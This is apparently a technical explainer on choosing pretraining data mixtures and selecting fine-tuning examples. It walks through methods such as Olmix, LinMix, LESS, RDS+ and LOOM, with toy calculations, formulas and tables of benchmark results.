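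Suppose there are two domains and two tasks, with c = 0.5 for both tasks, A_1 = (−1, 0.2) and A_2 = (0.2, −1). Each domain then helps one task and slightly hurts the other. With 30% of the first domain and 70% of the second, the exponent for task 1 is −1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.16, and the predicted loss is 0.5 + e^−0.16, or 1.35. The other values follow in the same way:

| Mixture | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
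|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 50/50 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Moving to 50/50 gives the best average of any mixture, an improvement of 0.02, but makes task 2 worse by 0.14. The optimisation minimises only the average, so it doesn't limit how much worse one task can get as long as the average improves.

An exponential rises with its exponent, so the formula's best predicted mixture for a single task is the one with the lowest A_i·p, which puts all the weight on one domain. The calculation produces a blend only because different tasks do best with different domains, or because something else constrains the weights.

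### The penalty and the cap

Olmix holds the weights back in two ways. The full problem is to minimise

average of f_i(p) + λ · Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j), with p_j ≤ k·N_j / R for every domain j

where q is the natural mixture. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals the natural mixture and grows as p moves away from it. Chen and colleagues recommend λ = 0.05.

The inequality caps repetition. N_j is the number of tokens in domain j, R is the length of the planned run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of passes, usually four. Suppose code makes up 5% of the pool and the run is as long as the pool. A mixture with 40% code would go through the code eight times. With k = 4, code can make up at most 20% of the mixture.

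The cap on repeating data changes the chosen mixture a good deal. As Chen and colleagues relaxed it from two passes to no limit, the share of web pages about software development kept rising and the share of literature kept falling. Under the tighter caps, literature apparently got much of its weight because it was plentiful enough to fill the rest of the run once the more useful text was used up.

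The penalty's benefit is more puzzling, because the penalty worsens the predicted score by design. Chen and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.01 and 0.05. The mixture found with no penalty had the best predicted score and the one found with the largest penalty had the worst, but the largest penalty produced the best one-billion-parameter model.

They attribute this to noise in the predictions. The formulas fit imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and measured scores on mixtures not used to fit them. Going from 30 million parameters to a billion adds more error. An exact solver searches the whole space of mixtures for the lowest prediction, so it tends to pick a mixture whose prediction is too optimistic. Such errors are more likely far from the natural mixture, where fewer proxy models were trained.

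If the natural mixture in the two-task example is 30/70, a penalty of 0.05 moves the answer from 50/50 to about 46/54 and raises the predicted average by less than 0.001. The predicted curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so stopping close to it is almost as good as reaching it, even when the formula is right.

### Which details mattered

The size of the proxies mattered only up to about 15 million parameters. RegMix, an influential earlier method with the same three steps, recommended one-million-parameter proxies, but these reached a rank correlation of only 0.73. That is not very surprising, because Chen and colleagues' model of that size represents each token with just 16 numbers. They also found from RegMix's public code that its "one million" model actually had closer to 15 million parameters, which removes most of the disagreement.

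The number of proxies can be modest too. Each task's formula has m + 1 unknowns, where m is the number of domains, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. In tests with 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics, the shortfall from the best known mixture depended only on the number of runs per domain, and it was close to zero from about 3(m + 1) runs. The number of runs needed in these tests therefore grew linearly with the number of domains, whereas earlier work had assumed it must grow with the square. For 24 topics, 3(m + 1) is 75 runs, compared with the 512 that RegMix used for 17 domains.

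The choice of formula explains part of the difference. RegMix fits boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small branching rules. These are flexible but need a lot of data, and 118 runs were not enough for them to fit well in this comparison. Among the formulas compared, BiMix, which uses power laws, fitted best at 25 runs, and the exponential form fitted best at 75 or more. This dependence on the number of runs probably explains why each earlier paper reported that its own formula worked well. Chen and colleagues also noticed that RegMix had used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting and to report its accuracy, which makes a fit look better than it is.

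Other choices made a visible difference in the one-billion-parameter models:

| Choice | Average bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One formula per task | 0.765 |
| One formula each for mathematics, code and question answering | 0.777 |
| One formula for the overall average | 0.774 |
| Proxy mixtures centred on the natural mixture | 0.765 |
| Proxy mixtures centred on an already optimised mixture | 0.763 |
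| Proxy mixtures centred on a deliberately bad mixture | 0.797 |
| Cap applied only when choosing the final weights | 0.765 |
| Cap applied to the proxies' mixtures as well | 0.786 |

The scores come without margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The most instructive result is in the last row, where proxies were trained only on mixtures that the large model could actually use. Training a proxy on an unusable mixture, such as one with far too much code, still helps show how code affects a model, so excluding such mixtures leaves less information for fitting the formulas.

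When the domains were web topics, it worked better to leave some out of some proxy runs, perhaps because a few topics, such as adult content, are best left out altogether. But training every proxy model on all the domains worked better when they were whole sources that people had already picked for their quality.

### Updating a mixture

Developers usually choose a mixture more than once, because colleagues add, clean and remove datasets during development. Each change would require a new set of proxies, so Olmix keeps the ratios between the old weights. Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fourth is added. The developer treats the old mixture as one domain and looks for only two weights. If these are 0.4 for the old mixture and 0.6 for the new domain, the full mixture is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

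The shortcut works poorly when the new text serves the same tasks as some of the old text. Adding code repositories, for example, changes how useful web pages about software development are. In that case, it helps to recompute the weight of the overlapping topic as well.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a sequence of five updates that took the pool from 24 domains to 64. The last column shows how much better the final one-billion-parameter model scored than one trained on the natural mixture:

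| Procedure | Proxy runs in total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Start again, with fewer proxies each time | 267 | 10.8% |
| Reuse all unaffected weights | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse most weights, recompute overlapping ones | 272 | 12.0% |

The best mixture from the last procedure matched the natural mixture's final score after about 20,000 of 61,000 training steps, which makes it 3.05 times as data-efficient. Even all 832 proxies together took less compute than one of the one-billion-parameter models.

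These are improvements in bits per byte, not in the share of questions answered correctly. They also depend on the assumed length of the training run. Chen and colleagues set the cap as if the run would last one trillion tokens. When they set it for six trillion, about the length of Olmo 3's pretraining, the gain shrank to 7%.

The weights show why. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, rose from 0.5% in the natural mixture to 13.6% in the optimised one, which is the most it could have. It holds 34 billion tokens, so the maximum of four passes supplies 136 billion, or 13.6% of a one-trillion-token run but only 2.3% of a six-trillion-token run. The limit on repetition therefore holds the most useful text to a smaller share of a longer run, even if the optimiser would otherwise assign it more.

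The test models trained on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the assumed run, so none used more than 40% of any domain. The experiment therefore did not test the assumption that four passes are harmless, which rests on the earlier research on repeated text.

The 12% improvement is measured against the natural mixture, which did badly in Held and colleagues' ranking when text was plentiful, as it was here. A simple rule such as UniMax might have achieved some of that improvement without any proxy models.

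The individual weights don't mean very much either. Recomputing the mixture from scratch gave academic PDFs about transportation 0.2% of the mixture, and partial reuse gave them 6.9%, yet the two procedures scored almost the same. Many different mixtures seem to be about equally good, and which one gets picked depends on noise in the fit.

### How the Olmo 3 mixture came about

For Olmo 3 itself, Ettinger and colleagues used an earlier form of the procedure, with about five proxies per domain, a guided search instead of an exact solver, and a limit of roughly four to seven passes. They set the mixture in three rounds, starting with the web topics and the balance between sources, then the balance between programming languages, and finally the topics of the academic PDFs, which were ready much later than the rest.

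The Olmo 3 team's own web collection was unfinished when the first round began, so they optimised the topic mix on DCLM and expected the preferences to carry over. In the second round, they fixed code at 25% of the test mixture and adjusted only the proportions of programming languages within it.

With the new topic weights, a one-billion-parameter model improved by 0.056 bits per byte on average compared with the natural mixture, and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. It got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. This is a milder form of the trade-off in the two-task example. The new language weights favoured Python over Java and Markdown and brought modest gains on all but two coding benchmarks.

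For web text, Ettinger and colleagues also repeated the pages with the highest quality scores within each topic and dropped those with the lowest. In one example, they dropped the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. They set how often to repeat pages at each quality level so that each topic supplied exactly the number of tokens the mixture assigned to it.

FineMath makes up 2.6% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, which is about four and a half passes over the dataset. Encyclopedia articles make up 0.04%, roughly their natural share. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of data mixing, give encyclopedias as the typical source that developers upsample by hand, so the automatic procedure did not just reproduce developers' usual choices.

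### What the optimisation aimed at

The *Olmix* study held out no tasks. Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on mixtures that were not used to fit them, but they report the 12% improvement on the same 52 tasks they used to choose the weights. The result therefore shows that the method improves the scores it is used to optimize, but it is not evidence about a model's other abilities.

The choice of tasks is itself a kind of weighting. Half of the tasks are code or mathematics, and 17 are the same set of small programming problems, each in a different programming language. Each of these 17 counts as much in the average as a whole reading comprehension benchmark. Given this weighting, it is unsurprising that the optimised mixtures raised Python from 0.3% to between 5% and 7% and cut web pages about politics from about 10% to between 1% and 3.5%. The tasks don't measure what a model loses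 by having fewer of those pages.

Ettinger and colleagues confirmed that the choice of tasks influences the mixture. When they switched to a task set that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 beat Marin 32B, another fully open model, on all four held-out benchmarks. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 77.6 against 70.1. But the two models differ in midtraining and much else, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture. A later section covers losses on benchmarks that nobody targeted.

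### LinMix: a different set of experiments

In *LinMix* (October 2026), Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk keep the three steps but change which mixtures the proxies train on. They argue that random mixtures around the natural one make a badly designed experiment because the mixtures are too similar. The scores then differ little, and it is hard to tell which domain caused a difference.

LinMix instead picks extreme mixtures. To build a proxy's mixture, it puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap in turn until the mixture reaches 100%. With five domains, A to E, each capped at 40%, the order C, A, E, B, D gives 40% C, 40% A and 20% E. The next proxy uses the reverse order, which gives 40% D, 40% B and 20% E. Nearly every domain is either at its cap or absent, and the two mixtures barely overlap.

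Ordinary linear regression then estimates how much each domain is worth compared with the average domain. LinMix builds the final mixture by filling the most valuable domain to its cap, then the next, and so on, with no search or penalty. For a single target, this is similar to Olmix, because the exponential formula also favours whichever mixture has the lowest weighted sum. The two methods differ mainly in the experiments used to produce their estimates.

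They also suggest another reason the exact optimum failed in *Olmix*. The best predicted mixture usually lies at the edge of what the caps permit, while the proxies cluster around the natural mixture, so the formula has to extrapolate. LinMix instead trains its proxies at the edge.

Baniecki and colleagues compared the approaches with one-billion-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens. With 24 topics, predictions were good either way, and LinMix did as well as its rivals or better. They then divided the same web text into 288 domains by both topic and format, such as news or academic writing. Conventional mixtures now gave poor predictions, with a rank correlation between predicted and measured scores of at most 0.39, even with 1,024 proxies. On one benchmark, the conventional proxies' scores varied only a fifth as much as those of LinMix's proxies, which left little to learn from.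 LinMix's final models were 11% more accurate on average than the best alternative.

In a larger test, with four-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, LinMix achieved relative gains of 46% on a set of Python problems and 14% on GSM8K. Models with so little training probably score low on both, so the gains in percentage points may be much smaller.

The comparison is a little unfair to Olmix. Baniecki and colleagues rejected any random mixture that broke the caps, and restricting the proxies this way had hurt results in the *Olmix* tests. Still, the 3(m + 1) rule gives 867 runs for 288 domains, and 1,024 were not enough. The rule worked for up to 24 topics but probably does not extend to hundreds of domains without better-chosen mixtures.

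LinMix also shows that a narrow target can produce an odd mixture. HellaSwag is a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage, often about an everyday activity. With HellaSwag as the only target, the linear rule filled four topics to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A version with diminishing returns for each topic added four more, including games and fashion, and this less extreme mixture gave better results.

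Baniecki and colleagues used each benchmark's training questions to choose the mixtures, then tested the models on different questions from the same benchmark. This rules out tuning to the particular questions tested, but a model trained on those four topics could be much worse at history or law and still get the same score.

### From small models to large ones

In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat some error as unavoidable when researchers save compute by experimenting on small models and applying the results to large ones. The dispute is over how large that error is.

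The direct comparisons are fairly encouraging. In *Olmix*, the rank correlation between proxies and one-billion-parameter models was about 0.89. Baniecki and colleagues found that a linear formula fitted to 30-million-parameter proxies could rank models of 60 and 100 million parameters with a correlation of at least 0.95. With conventional mixtures the correlation was no higher than 0.42, so some apparent failures of transfer may have occurred because the small-model experiments didn't measure anything.

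*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* reports contrary evidence. In one experiment, the order of importance of the domains reversed when training used ten times as much data. In another, also at ten times the data, the losses on Stack Exchange and the forum Hacker News clearly departed from the predictions of curves fitted to short runs. The paper uses these cases to motivate a rival method, and they show that reversals happen but not how often.

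The two sets of results can both be right. The correlation in *Olmix* covers mixtures of widely varying quality, and it is easy to rank a good mixture above a terrible one. An optimiser has to choose among the best few, where the differences are small and a reversal is most likely. *Olmix* itself contains a hint of this. Chen and colleagues found that mixtures chosen with separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering beat those chosen with a single formula for the average in 30-million-parameter models, but not in one-billion-parameter models. The penalty for departing from the natural mixture partly guards against such reversals.

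The jump in scale from proxies to final model was far larger for Olmo 3 than in any of these tests. Its biggest model has 32 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as each proxy, and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 3 billion for each proxy. The direct comparisons with the natural mixture used models with one billion parameters. Measuring the gain at full size would require training a second 32-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens from the natural mixture.

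## LESS: choosing fine-tuning examples by their gradients

DoReMi and Olmix set the shares of whole domains. In fine-tuning, developers can judge examples one at a time because the pool is far smaller, and they often want one particular skill, such as answering questions in Bengali. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proposed LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search), which chooses the examples whose gradients point the same way as those of a few samples of the target task. It beat random choice in all their main tests. Later studies found that its scores predict the loss on the target samples well. The gains in task performance are less dependable, and methods that need less compute sometimes match or beat it.

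### The gradient score

One gradient step on a training example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on a validation example v changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

ℓ_new(v) − ℓ(v) ≈ ∇ℓ(v) · (θ_new − θ) = −η ∇ℓ(v) · ∇ℓ(z)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. This is the same *gradient score* that DoGE uses, but LESS applies it to single examples instead of whole domains. The score is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

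A toy model with two parameters shows what the score measures. Let η be 0.01 and the validation gradient (2, 1). Let (−2, 1) be the gradient of a second task that nobody is measuring. A candidate with gradient (1, 1) changes the validation loss by −0.01 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1), or −0.03. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Candidate's gradient | Change in validation loss | Change in the other task's loss |
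|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| (−1, 3) | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The score ranks (1, 1) higher, even though it makes the second task worse. The other candidate would have improved both tasks, and its total improvement is three times as large. This happens because the formula doesn't include the second task's gradient, not because the estimate is wrong.

The score also treats examples as if their effects added up. Two copies of a high-scoring example get the same score, although the second copy teaches the model much less than the first.

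### What LESS adds

The formula describes one step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds, and the gradients change along the way. LESS therefore adds up scores from several *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. Later checkpoints depend on the training data, which LESS has yet to choose, so Xia and colleagues start with a short warm-up. They train on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each of four passes. With Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, most of LESS's advantage over random choice depended on the warm-up. LESS averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks with four checkpoints, 47.8 with one, and 46.2 with gradients from the model before any warm-up. Random choice averaged 46.0.

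LESS's second change is to replace the training example's gradient with Γ(z), the update that the Adam optimiser would make. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam rather than plain gradient steps. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so a parameter with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

Gradients are also very large, with one number for every parameter, so LESS shrinks them in two steps. First, it freezes the original model and computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter. For Llama 2 7B, each gradient then has 135 million numbers, under 2% of the model's size. Second, it multiplies each gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.

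The last change corrects a bias towards short answers. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and averages over many tokens tend to be smaller. With plain inner products, the examples chosen for MMLU had answers of 11 tokens on average, compared with 105 for a random sample, and the trained models did worse than with random data on two of the three benchmarks. LESS instead uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which doesn't depend on their magnitudes. In the toy model, a candidate with gradient (4, −2) has an inner product of 6 with the validation gradient, twice that of (1, 1), but its cosine is 0.6, compared with 0.95 for (1, 1), so LESS would rank it lower.

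Together these changes give

score(z, v) = Σ_i η_i · cos(∇ℓ(v; θ_i), Γ(z; θ_i))

where θ_i is the i-th checkpoint and η_i the average learning rate leading up to it. If the target has several parts, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, LESS averages the validation gradients within each part and gives every candidate its best score on any of them. It then keeps the top 5% of the pool. Computing gradient features for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Scoring them for a new target took less than a minute.

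### How this differs from influence functions

*Influence functions*, an older tool from statistics, answer a related question. They ask how the finished model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The answer depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

change in validation loss ∝ −∇ℓ(v) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

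The inverse Hessian shrinks movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, because further training would soon push the model back. This can change which example ranks highest. Suppose the toy model's curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The candidate (1, 1) then scores 2 × ¼ + 1 × 1 = 1.5 and (−1, 3) scores −2 × ¼ + 1 × 3 = 2.5, which reverses their ranking.

Influence functions come closer to answering the question a developer cares about, since LESS can only estimate the effect of one training step at a time. But a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, and Xia and colleagues cite studies that found the estimates fragile. A later section covers using influence estimates to trace bad behaviour to training data.

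Even LESS takes too much compute for large pools, since it needs a gradient for every candidate. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) avoids computing these gradients. The inner product is symmetric, so a step on z lowers the loss on v by about as much as a step on v lowers the loss on z. A developer can therefore train briefly on the validation set and see which candidates' losses change most. In most of the paper's experiments, this gave a lower test loss than LESS. But the experiments used 1,024 validation examples, far more than the handful that LESS was designed for, and did not test whether the models gave better answers.

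Another option is to compute the gradients on a smaller model. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compress the target model and train the compressed copy to match the original's gradients. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy yielded better data selections than the ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

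### The original results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam; TyDiQA, questions about short passages in nine languages; and BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The validation sets had only 285, 9 and 69 examples, respectively. The training pool mixed older language-processing datasets, examples of worked reasoning, and answers written by people.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
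|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
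| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. The paper's text slightly overstates the gain over random selection, giving it as two to five points. In two cases, both on MMLU, the model did best without fine-tuning, which a comparison with random data alone would not have shown.

The examples LESS chose often looked sensible. Given a question in Bengali about a passage, LESS picked a question about an English passage, which is the same task in another language. A word-matching method and one based on the model's internal representations both picked different tasks that happened to be in Bengali, including hate speech classification. For MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, LESS picked examples whose answers averaged 15 tokens. Some of the gain on MMLU may come from practice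 with short, multiple-choice answers more than from relevant knowledge.

Data selected using Llama 2 7B also worked for Mistral 7B. But Llama 2 7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 on TyDiQA when trained on data selected using three smaller Pythia models, compared with 52.7 when trained on random data.

### A simpler rival at larger scale

Xia and colleagues selected about 13,500 examples, but developers of real assistants often train on hundreds of thousands, drawn from pools of millions. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, using seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and chat.

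Their best method, RDS+, needs no gradients. It runs each example through the model and takes the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the last layer produces for each token. It averages these, giving more weight to later tokens, whose hidden states reflect more of the text. It compares examples by the cosine between their averages. It builds the training set by *round-robin* selection, going through the validation examples in turn and adding the closest remaining candidate for each.

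The following table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B when each method chose 10,000 examples separately for each test:

| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Similarity, small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, large embedding model (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
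| Random, in proportion to the pool | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

The bottom three methods score examples by a model's loss on them, without reference to a target. All three did worse than random choice, and they got worse with more data to choose from. For the two that pick the highest scores, one likely reason is that a larger pool contains more examples with extreme scores, so selecting by a poor score can bring in more bad examples. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the full pool because that would have required computing gradients for all 5.8 million examples three times.

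LESS had a lower average score than RDS+ over the seven tests, but one coding test accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total gap. LESS scored 19.6 on that test and RDS+ scored 31.8. On TyDiQA, LESS did better than RDS+, with 57.5 against 52.3. Each of these scores comes from a single training run.

In the original LESS study, choosing examples by the similarity of their hidden states did worse than choosing at random. That version used only the last token's hidden state, while RDS+ averages the hidden states of all tokens. A small change in how a method represents the text can apparently matter more than whether it uses gradients.

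Ivison and colleagues then used RDS+ to choose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. The resulting model averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random choice and 49.5 for Tülu 2, a mixture assembled by hand. It also matched a model trained on the whole pool, which is about 18 times as large as the chosen set. More than half of the gain over random choice came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2. Scores on MMLU and BBH fell slightly.

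Selecting data takes compute that a developer could instead use to train on more randomly chosen examples. For the same total compute, counting both selection and training, RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

### The 2026 re-examination

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused their results to differ. LESS and RDS+ use different scores, different data pools, and different rules for turning scores into a training set. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (ICML, 2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues varied these parts one at a time.

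Nayak and colleagues used five targets: BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The methods chose 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from one of two pools of about 200,000. One pool came from the Tülu 2 data and the other from Dolci Instruct, the newer collection behind Olmo 3. The researchers trained five models of three to seven billion parameters on the chosen examples, then compared them with models trained on random examples and with the same models before any fine-tuning (the *zero-shot* baseline).

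The first experiment tested whether training on examples scored as closer to the target gives a lower loss on it. For each score, they ranked the Tülu pool from nearest to farthest, cut the ranking into ten groups, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, the loss on the validation examples rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest on all five targets. RDS+ and ordinary text embeddings showed little or no such pattern. On BBH, the examples that RDS+ ranked as least relevant gave the lowest loss.

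Test scores also followed the LESS ranking on four of the five targets, though less closely. A lower loss did not always mean a better model, as Xia and colleagues had warned in 2024. On four of the five targets, training on the nearest group chosen by text embeddings gave higher test scores than training on the nearest group chosen by LESS, despite a much higher validation loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of a reference answer, while a benchmark usually counts only whether the final answer is right.

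The second experiment compared budgets, using Llama 2 7B and the Tülu pool. LESS had the lowest validation loss at every budget and the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ scored highest on GSM8K. Random selection usually did worse at small budgets but caught up as the budgets grew, and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro it often matched or beat several of the popular methods.

The rule for choosing examples also mattered. The original LESS rule, which keeps the candidates with the highest score for any validation example, did consistently worse than the alternatives on three of five targets. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it selects data that helps with only some of the validation examples, since a few of them can account for most of the top scores. Round-robin selection did best at small budgets. At larger budgets, the best rules used optimal transport to select a set that resembled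 the validation set as a whole.

Most of these findings changed with the second pool, Dolci Instruct. LESS still predicted validation loss well, but RDS+ and text embeddings often matched or beat it on BBH, GSM8K and coding. LESS kept its lead only on TyDiQA, and no selection rule was best throughout. Fine-tuning did not help some newer models. Qwen3 4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected sets, perhaps because it had nothing left to learn from the pool or because its pretraining data had included the test questions.

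The paper's abstract describes LESS as the only representation whose similarity "consistently predicts performance". The detailed results support that for validation loss, but for test scores they show a tendency that varies with the model, task and pool.

Nayak and colleagues also computed LESS scores with models of only 135 million parameters. On three of the five targets, at larger budgets, small models' scores gave a better selection of training data for Llama 2 7B than its own scores did. Scoring with small models takes less compute, but this result casts some doubt on the theory behind LESS. If LESS worked because it accurately predicted the model's own training steps, the model's own gradients should have given the best selection.

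### Why the advantage shrinks

This is partly because selection takes the most useful examples first, so a larger budget has to include less useful ones. When the budget covers the whole pool, selection and random choice produce the same training set.

Nayak and colleagues prove a more formal version. Under certain assumptions, the loss on the test questions is at most a sum of several terms, which include the distance between the selected set and the validation set and the distance between the validation set and the test questions. Selection can reduce only the first of these two distances. The second could be large, because the validation set has only 8 examples for GSM8K and 9 for TyDiQA.

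They also bound how much the best possible selection can gain over random choice. The main term that depends on the budget B shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the method compares examples. For LESS, d is 8,192, so this term falls by only about 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples. In the experiments, the advantage over random choice shrank much faster. The bound is therefore little help in predicting the actual rate unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues think is possible. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

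### Fitting the noise in a batch

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) identified a flaw in a related family of methods that choose data during fine-tuning. At each step, these methods compute the gradient of every example in a batch of candidates, then update the model on only some of those examples. Because they have no validation set, they look for a subset whose combined gradient matches that of the whole batch.

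At best, then, such a method reproduces the update from using the whole batch. It also tends to wrongly favor examples with noisy gradients. Each gradient contains some signal shared with other examples and some noise of its own. Because the batch average includes every example's own gradient, each example's similarity to itself raises its score, and the noisiest examples' scores rise the most.

In a batch of three examples with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), the first two agree and the third is an outlier. The batch average is (0.67, 1), and its inner product is 0.67 with each of the first two gradients and 3 with the third. The outlier looks like the best match because of its own contribution to the average, which accounts for all of its score.

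The remedy is to compare each example with the average of the *other* examples:

in-batch score of j = (1/B) · Σ_i g_i · g_j

leave-one-out score of j = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j

B is the batch size and g_i is the gradient of example i. In the small batch, the first two examples now score 0.5 each and the outlier scores 0. The problem is a form of overfitting, like judging a model by its accuracy on its training data, and the remedy is a form of cross-validation.

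Their method, LOOM, uses these scores to pick and weight half of every batch of 128. They tested it on four tasks, training on each task's own data, and averaged the results:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Four in-batch matching methods | 53.4 to 54.2 | 67.7 to 68.5 |
| GREATS, guided by five validation examples per task | 54.6 | 68.9 |
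| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

As the argument predicts, no in-batch method beat the whole batch. When Chen and colleagues put each example's own gradient back into LOOM's target and changed nothing else, the average on Llama fell by 2.8 points. In another test, they gave 20% of the training questions wrong answers. Two of the in-batch methods chose these corrupted examples more often than chance, at 27.5% and 29.8% of their picks, compared with 3.6% for LOOM.

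Training on half a batch can work better than training on all of it only if some examples are much noisier than others. Chen and colleagues derive the exact condition and find that most real batches meet it, though one science dataset with short, uniform examples stayed close to the threshold.

LESS avoids this mistake because its validation examples are separate from the pool. But an average over nine validation gradients is still a noisy target. Chen and colleagues give this kind of noise as a reason LOOM beat GREATS, since each LOOM score uses 127 other examples and GREATS had five.

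LOOM cannot target a task that differs from its training data. GREATS did better than LOOM on TyDiQA, where the training pool was mixed and the target was separate. LOOM also favours examples that agree with the majority, so it can neglect small sources. Chen and colleagues warn that it might filter out minority dialects or uncommon viewpoints along with errors.

### Long reasoning texts

Gradient matching has trouble with worked solutions thousands of tokens long, which current models often train on. In *DeGMatch* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues selected 10,000 mathematical solutions from a pool of 93,000, using 50 reference problems for each target. They found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among the candidates' gradients, and that these directions were much the same across targets. A ranking by gradient similarity therefore mostly reflects what long solutions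 have in common. This fits a finding by Kim and colleagues, cited in the LOOM paper, that gradient similarity depends more on the format of an answer than on its meaning.

On eight mathematics tests, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0 when fine-tuned on random examples, 57.0 on examples chosen by LESS and 58.2 on examples chosen by RDS+. Choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7. DeGMatch, which removes the shared directions before comparing gradients, reached 60.7.

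Each of these sets contained 10,000 examples, but the amount of text varied. The random set had 60 million tokens, the LESS set 71 million, the RDS+ set 85 million, the DeGMatch set 87 million and the set of longest solutions 142 million. Some of the gain over random choice may therefore come from training on more text. DeGMatch's lead over RDS+ is better evidence for the method, because those two sets have almost the same number of tokens.

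### Effects on other tasks

Like the *Olmix* study, most of these experiments include scores only for the tasks the data was chosen for. Ivison and colleagues ran one of the few checks on other abilities. They used RDS+ to select two sets of 939,000 examples from the pool behind Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each. One set targeted all seven tests, and the other only Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat requests.

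| Test | Balanced random | Aimed at all seven tests | Aimed at Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 72.4 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.6 | 66.6 | 59.7 |
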